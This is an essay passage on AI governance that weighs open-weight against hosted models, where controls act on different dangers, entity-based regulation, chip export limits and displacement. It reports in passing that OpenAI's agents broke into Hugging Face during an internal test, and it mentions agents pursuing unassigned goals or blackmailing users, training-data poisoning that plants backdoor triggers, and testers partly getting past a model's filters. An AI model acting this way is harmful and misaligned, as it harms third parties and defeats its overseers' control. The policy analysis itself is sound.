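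Christensen's theory can explain this mixture, because it says a product becomes a commodity only once it is better than customers need. A company that wants tidy meeting notes may already have a better model than it needs. One that wants an agent to work on a large program for days probably doesn't, and will pay for a better one. If the theory holds, older and simpler abilities will become cheap while the developers of the best models keep earning high profits, and the weights of those models will remain worth protecting from theft.

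### How open weights differ from open-source software

Another weakness of the comparison with Linux concerns how people improve a model. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) examined Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's claim that open models would succeed as Linux had. They found the two less alike than he suggested, mainly because Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not the training data.

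A Linux programmer has the source code and can change any part of it, but someone with Llama's weights has only the result of training. They can fine-tune the model, but they can't work out from the weights exactly how it was made or rebuild it to a different design.

It is hard for outsiders to contribute to an open-weight model. Intel and AMD regularly improve the parts of Linux that support their chips, and Linux's maintainers combine that work with everyone else's. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't offer Meta changes to a model's weights in this way, because nobody can reliably predict what else a change would affect. Outsiders also can't easily take a model in a new direction. Apple built the foundations of its Mac operating system from open-source code, but an engineer outside Meta couldn't have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3.

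Finding faults is also less useful in a model than in software. A programmer who discovers a security flaw in Linux can often trace the cause and submit a fix, while someone who notices that a model overuses the word "delve" can only guess which training text is responsible.

Nobel and colleagues perhaps overstate the distinction. Some developers, including the Instella-MoE team, publish information about their training data, and distillation can transfer skills without the original training text. But most well-known open models fit their description.

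Cost matters at least as much as missing data. A volunteer can improve Linux on a laptop, but a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The best open-weight models therefore come from a few companies that can afford to train them and choose to publish them. If those companies stopped publishing, people could keep using the existing models, but volunteers couldn't carry on the work as they could with Linux.

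In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) defends the comparison with open source but accepts much of this. Siegel, who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, says openness is "a favor" if a company can end it whenever it likes. He concedes that the most advanced training may stay with the tech giants, but argues that much of what the world needs doesn't require it. He wants governments, companies and charities to pay for open models, including their data and training code.

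Even releasing complete source code doesn't always spread power. Nobel and colleagues note that Google develops Chromium, the open-source basis of its browser, and that Microsoft and others build their own browsers on it. Google still has great influence over how the web develops.

### Profit and harm in different places

O'Reilly and Christensen were explaining where companies can make money, and the same place may or may not be useful for preventing harm. Network Solutions could do both because everyone needed the same register of domain names. As the company that ran the register, it could charge for a name or remove it for everybody. NavTeq also profited from a database that was expensive to copy, but it could not tell whether a driver was using its maps to commit a crime.

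Model weights differ from the software in O'Reilly's examples because they contain much of what the developer got from its data. Google's source code would have been of little use to a thief without the index of the web. A person who downloads Kimi K3 gets the equivalent of both the code and a compressed, imperfect index. The copy gradually becomes outdated, but the chemistry it learned will stay accurate for longer than search results do.

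Context is valuable to companies because people return to the same service every day. A criminal who wants an exploit doesn't need an assistant that knows his calendar or his writing style, so rules on context would hardly affect him.

They could do much more about harms that come from the stored data itself. A company that remembers a user's conversations about depression could use them to sell that user things. Moure and colleagues would separate intimate conversations from advertising, let people correct or delete what a system has inferred about them, and switch off long-term memory by default when someone asks about health or money problems. The company that holds the memory is well placed to do all of this, whether its model is closed or open.

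Lower prices can reduce a host's profit from misuse of a model's abilities while increasing the danger. A host earns very little from each attack run on a cheap model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and many more people can afford to attempt one.

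## Which control point suits which danger, and who argues for each

A control that works well in one case can be useless in another, even when the harm to the victim is identical. If an attacker runs a downloaded model, no company can stop the attack by closing an account. The same attack through a hosted model such as Claude would have to get past the host's filters.

Timing also affects the choice. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish measures that prevent harm, such as testing a model before release, from measures that respond to it, such as reporting incidents. Prevention matters most when harm happens quickly, but someone has to predict the harm correctly. Developers pay for prevention first and usually pass the cost on to customers. When a response comes late, victims suffer the harm and then have to seek compensation.

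### Strangers with hosted and downloaded models

Suppose a criminal wants a hosted model to write malware. The host can refuse him an account or filter his requests. If he gets through, the host can still find him in its logs, suspend him and block his technique for everyone. Guarding the weights doesn't help, because he doesn't need a copy of them. Limits on chips don't help, because his requests use a tiny share of a data centre that serves millions of other people.

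The evidence for these controls is fairly good, though much of it comes from the companies themselves. Outside testers needed hours or days to get even partway past Fable 5's filters. The controls work less well against someone who poses as many ordinary customers, as the laboratories with 24,000 fraudulent accounts did.

If the criminal downloads GLM-5.3 instead, its developers were the last people who could have limited the model itself, because they chose the training data and decided to publish the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better for virology than for hacking, and the main experiments on this method used models far smaller than today's best.

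Once a model's weights are published, the developer's filters and licence make no difference to the criminal. The useful defences are then mostly on the victim's side, such as an updated browser or an email scanner. If the criminal rents chips, the compute provider's billing records might help police identify him afterwards.

### A state that steals the weights

The developer has to act first to guard against theft of the weights, by keeping few copies and limiting how fast data can leave its servers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that this risk begins as soon as the weights exist. A developer can end misuse of a public service by taking it offline, but a spy can still steal the weights when nobody is using the model. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build a more powerful model.

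A developer that notices a state stealing its model weights can cut the connection before the copy is complete. Once the state has a complete copy, the main remaining limit is the number of chips it can run the model on. Export controls might reduce that number, but a state is likely to have enough chips for a few copies. The developer's filters and account checks don't protect against misuse of the stolen copy, because they run on the developer's own servers. Leaving dangerous data out of training may also achieve little, because a state can add classified data of its own.

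All of this is hard to test from outside, because developers keep the details of their defences secret.

### A developer's own agents

Crash tests make sense for cars because the main danger is to the people who will use them. METR argues that AI is different because a company can endanger the public before it releases anything. An employee could misuse an unreleased model, or agents running on it could pursue goals nobody gave them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the safeguards on the company's public products weren't running.

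The developer can act earliest by training the model to respect limits and by choosing tests that don't reward cheating. Isolation and monitoring come next. Once an attack starts, the developer can shut the agents down and the victim can block them, if somebody notices. Customer checks are irrelevant, and a test just before public launch comes too late. METR recommends testing models before a company uses them widely internally, monitoring that use and protecting whistleblowers.

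The evidence here depends heavily on one incident, and partly on OpenAI's own account of it.

### Corrupted training data

Someone can plant documents in a public dataset months before anyone runs the finished model, so the earliest control is to check the sources and text before training. Ball includes this check among the tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility.

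If somebody later discovers the phrase that triggers a backdoor, a host can block the phrase or return to an older model. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and a corrected file. Controls on chips don't help, because a training run with 250 poisoned documents looks the same as a clean one. Guarding the weights doesn't help either, because the backdoor is already in them.

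This is the most uncertain of the five cases, because the poisoning experiments used models much smaller than today's best.

In the table, an asterisk marks a judgement that rests on thin evidence:

| Danger | Acts earliest | Can still act after harm begins | Little or no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger misusing a hosted model | Host's account checks and filters | Host's logs, suspensions and fixes | Guarding weights, limits on chips |
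| Stranger misusing an open-weight model | Choice of training data*, decision to publish | Defences around the victim, compute provider's records* | Developer's filters and licence, guarding published weights |
| State stealing weights | Security around the weights* | Cutting the connection during the theft, limits on chips* | Filters and account checks |
| Developer's own agents before release | Training for good conduct*, isolation and monitoring* | Developer's shutdown, victim's defences | Customer checks, tests just before launch |
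| Corrupted training data | Checks on sources and text* | Host's block or return to an older model* | Limits on chips*, guarding weights* |

### Regulating companies or uses

In every row, the earliest control belongs to the developer or to the host, which are often the same company. This supports regulating mainly the company rather than any particular model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that regulation could, for example, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The paper compares AI with banking, where regulators supervise the bank because its failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

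Their best examples are dangers that a rule about a single model would miss. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological data and a much weaker model with such data. Each could look acceptable alone but be dangerous in combination with the other. Many small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model, even if none of them crosses a legal threshold.

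A rule that applies to companies rather than individual models also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Regulators could require a developer to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models, and to report big decisions in between. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

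The proposal deals least well with the danger in the second row of the table. If models well behind the frontier become able to help with biological weapons, supervising a few rich companies won't control everyone who has a copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and warn that strict rules on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

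A rule aimed at companies can also be too weak for those it covers. By August 2026, three US states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group. ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own commitments.

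Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House as an adviser, and he now works for OpenAI, one of the companies it would cover. The proposal doesn't obviously serve OpenAI, because a spending threshold would burden it and spare start-ups. But OpenAI might benefit from light rules that preserved public confidence in large developers.

The venture capital firm a16z would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. The argument is strongest for ordinary crimes such as fraud, which is illegal whatever tool the criminal uses. Rules on use also leave researchers and small developers free to experiment. a16z invests in technology start-ups, which would benefit from that freedom.

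In his earlier paper, Ball replies by imagining AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. Police would have to investigate each one, while the developer might have no duty to make the next 10,000 harder. Curl and Rozenshtein add that criminals respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. An anonymous attacker abroad may reasonably expect never to face a court.

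Rules on use can also be more burdensome than their supporters suggest. A bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer could have needed these documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules for users also make little sense when the danger is that an agent deceives or blackmails its own user.

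### Policing hosts or restricting chips

Stout applies his argument about distillation to misuse in general, and would place more responsibility on the companies that provide access to models. He borrows a principle from accident law, that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. His conclusion fits the outlook of Truth on the Market, the law and economics blog he writes for, whose contributors are generally wary of regulation.

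The principle doesn't always produce a clear answer. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a patient who relies on false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the company that deployed it could have added a warning, and the patient could have checked the advice. Each precaution has a different cost, and people can reasonably disagree about which cost is lowest.

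Stout's answer is probably still right for misuse of a hosted model, but a private copy of an open-weight model has no host to police it. He also wants AI companies to strengthen their own laboratories, which would help against theft and runaway agents.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries most about an authoritarian government that builds more powerful models than the United States and uses them for war or repression. Such a government might never publish its best model or offer it to customers, so neither a ban on open weights nor a filter on a public service would affect it. Because it would still need chips, Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling.

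He supports action against large-scale distillation for the same reason: it lets a developer with fewer chips get closer to the frontier. He also wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and an exemption for weaker models.

Amodei's case for chip controls depends on his claim that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Stout thinks export controls can at best delay China. He cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the restricted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in those technologies. Today's controls could still work, because advanced chips are unusually hard to make, but these findings make a permanent US advantage less likely.

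Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation might be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. If China refused, testing American models would do nothing about a dangerous Chinese one.

Amodei published his position on 27 July 2026, after critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a ban would shield American companies from competition but denied that this was his goal. His own proposals could also help Anthropic, since limits on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese rivals and Anthropic already tests its models extensively.

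### Who should answer for an open-weight model

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* offers a way to divide the duties. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, argues that people should answer for the decisions they control. A developer would be responsible for testing and release, and a website that distributes the file for showing where it came from and keeping it intact. A company that builds an agent would be responsible for its permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

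He compares this with road safety. Carmakers must meet safety standards, and drivers must pass a test. In many US states, a victim can also sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who later caused harm. No single rule has to prevent every accident.

Buytaert would let governments block a release only if the release would make a catastrophe much easier to cause and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that an open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. His views suit his business, since he co-founded Acquia, a company built around Drupal, but he calls for more regulation than many supporters of open software do.

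The second condition is sensible, but it could make any national block almost impossible to justify, because an official would have to show that no foreign developer was about to release something similar. Assigning responsibility also does little about a misuser who can't be found or can't pay, because by then nobody else controls his copy.

Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), objects to restrictions more strongly. It concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models also carry serious dangers, because a few companies would hold critical technology, outsiders might not notice its faults, and one failure could affect everyone who relied on it. Open weights, it argues, would let many teams look for faults and build defences.

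Amodei accepts much of the letter but doubts that wider access always favours defenders. In biology, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. This is the strongest reply to the letter, whose security argument is mostly about cyberattacks, where a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day.

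In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that Nvidia, which signed the letter, gains if many companies train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models, and academics, including Artzi, need shared models for research. He discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

Closed-model companies have interests on both sides. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the letter's first 25 signatories and would gain most from restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Ball, now at OpenAI, has nevertheless argued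 that open-weight models discourage investment in the frontier. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are better.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects governments to restrict open weights only after a first disaster. He thinks people resist paying for prevention but react strongly once a disaster has happened. He expects that criminals will probably use open models for hacking before anyone uses them for something worse, and that the damage will push governments to act. He therefore thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political influence and probably fail.

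He applies similar reasoning to biological weapons. Most attempts at bioterrorism fail, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would serve as a warning.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attack between those two stages, so the first warning could be a catastrophe. A ban after a smaller attack would also leave existing copies in circulation, so waiting is safe only if the models people have already downloaded couldn't be used for a much worse attack.

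Alexander belongs to the loose community of people who worry about AI taking over, and he wants the community to save its influence for that problem. This gives him a reason to avoid a fight over open weights. He also values the independence that open weights give users.

### When users move somewhere else

Strict control at one point can send people to another, an effect called displacement. If hosted models refuse security work or collect passport details, open-weight models become more attractive to both criminals and honest users. Hugging Face's staff switched to open-weight models after closed ones blocked their investigation. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new companies can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established ones may send customers to less scrupulous providers.

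Suppose 100 criminals a month try to misuse a hosted model and 20 succeed. A new filter blocks all 100. Forty give up, and 60 switch to an open-weight model on which one in ten succeeds. The filter reduces successful attacks from 20 to 6, although the host's records show none. If a better open-weight model then raises the success rate to one in five, 12 attacks succeed. The host also loses the chance to spot and report the 60 who switched.

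Displacement weakens a control but doesn't necessarily make it pointless. In this example, the filter still prevents 14 attacks a month at first, and 8 once the better open-weight model is available.

Amodei argues against a ban on Chinese open-weight models on the grounds that American businesses would probably pay for closed models or use American open ones, while criminals could keep the Chinese files. Most of the users displaced by a ban would therefore be people who weren't dangerous.

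If release rules require a developer to pass difficult tests before it sells a model but not before it uses the model internally, the developer has a reason to keep the model internal for longer. The public would see fewer dangerous products, but the risk of theft or runaway agents might rise. A rule on the company that also covered internal use would reduce the incentive to delay release.

Displacement matters less when the alternatives are poor. A state that wants the best model gains little from downloading an older one, and a frontier developer can't easily replace tens of thousands of advanced chips, at least in the short term.

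### The power that control gives to hosts

A host's power to block criminals also lets it block journalists, competitors or entire countries. Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected Anthropic's competitors, and the June 2026 order showed that a government can use this power too.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the Trump administration's approach to models like Mythos volatile. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison thinks the treatment of Fable 5 gave the industry good reason to worry about restrictions on open weights. Alexander similarly worries that people will enter an AI-dominated economy as either "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", depending on whether they can own the models they use.

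Power can also concentrate inside an AI company. METR warns that a few employees might secretly use very powerful models, for ideological or practical reasons. Customer checks don't limit those employees, and keeping the model from everyone else increases their advantage. METR therefore wants developers to disclose dangerous abilities, even in models they haven't released, and to explain how they decide when to build larger systems.

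Curl and Rozenshtein see advantages both in having many AI developers and in having a few large ones. With many developers, one may notice a fault that another missed, and a single mistake affects fewer people. But competition can lead developers to spend less on safety, and regulators have more companies to watch. A few large companies are easier to supervise until they have enough political influence to weaken the supervision.

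Open weights reduce users' dependence on hosts, but users still depend on the few organisations that can afford to train new models. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably supports some of the leading open developers, though outsiders can't tell how much. A country that relied entirely on those developers' models would be free of American hosts but would still depend on decisions in China about what to publish next.

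Strong government control over hosts would create another concentration of power. Ball warns that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review every AI answer that competes with their services, which would protect customers in some cases but mainly protect the professionals' incomes in others.

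Ball proposes that the government authorise several private organisations to compete to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would avoid giving one regulator control over the whole industry. But certifiers might compete by being lenient, so the government would have to supervise them closely. And if a certified developer's model helped a criminal empty someone's bank account, the victim could be unable to sue the developer, the only party with enough money to pay.
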